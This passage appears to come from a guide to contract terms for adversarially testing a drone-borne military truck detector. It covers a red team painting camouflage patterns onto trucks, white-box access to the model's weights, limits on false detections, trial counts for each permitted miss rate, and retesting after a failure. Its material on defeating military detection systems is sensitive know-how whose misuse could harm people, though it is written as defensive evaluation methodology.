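| Attacker | A red team chosen by the buyer has 30 working days to design patterns. It may paint or print on any outside surface of a truck, but may not change the truck's shape or hide it under a cover. |
| Access | The supplier provides the exact model installed on the drone, with its weights, threshold and defences, and a list of the sources of its training images. |
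| Conditions | The drone flies at 50 to 200 metres in daylight, under sun and cloud, over two kinds of terrain that the supplier does not know in advance. The test uses three types of truck. |
| Permitted loss | The detector finds at least 95 per cent of unpainted trucks, with no more than an agreed number of false boxes per flight. The test shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that each of the red team's two best patterns hides a truck on no more than 5 per cent of approaches. |
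| Retesting | Any change to the weights, threshold, camera or processor triggers the computed attacks. A new network design, height range or terrain triggers new flights. A new enemy pattern triggers a test of that pattern. |

A limit on false detections stops a supplier from passing the test by lowering the detector's confidence threshold until it reports every truck, shed and large rock. At that setting, no adversarial pattern would hide anything. The threshold must therefore stay the same throughout the test. The contract should also define what counts as a successful attack.

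Giving the red team the weights makes the test harder. It also means that if the detector passes, the result still holds when the enemy recovers a crashed drone, because the test already assumed an attacker with the model. Some suppliers will object that their weights are trade secrets. The red team could then work on the supplier's premises, provided that the supplier does not see the patterns before the flights.

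The buyer can leave out the ordinary decal that a research trial needs as a control, because a detector that misses a truck with a plain grey square on it has failed just as badly as one fooled by an adversarial pattern.

The number of trials needed depends largely on the permitted loss. At 5 per cent, the two patterns need 59 clean trials each, or 15 days in all at eight trials a day. A buyer whose analysts also check many images by hand might accept 20 per cent, which takes only 14 trials per pattern. A weapon that attacks without further review might justify a limit of 1 per cent, which takes 299 trials per pattern. Satellites are harder to test, because two passes a day over one site would take a month to provide 59 images, even without cloud. Aircraft pictures reduced to the satellite's resolution could replace some of the satellite images.

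The contract must also specify what happens if the detector fails. The supplier could have a fixed period to repair it, after which the red team would design new patterns against the repaired model. New patterns are needed because a detector trained to recognise the old ones could pass a repeat of the same test while remaining vulnerable to others. If the detector fails again, the buyer could reject it or accept it for a narrower job, such as sorting images for analysts who also check a sample of those it marks as empty.
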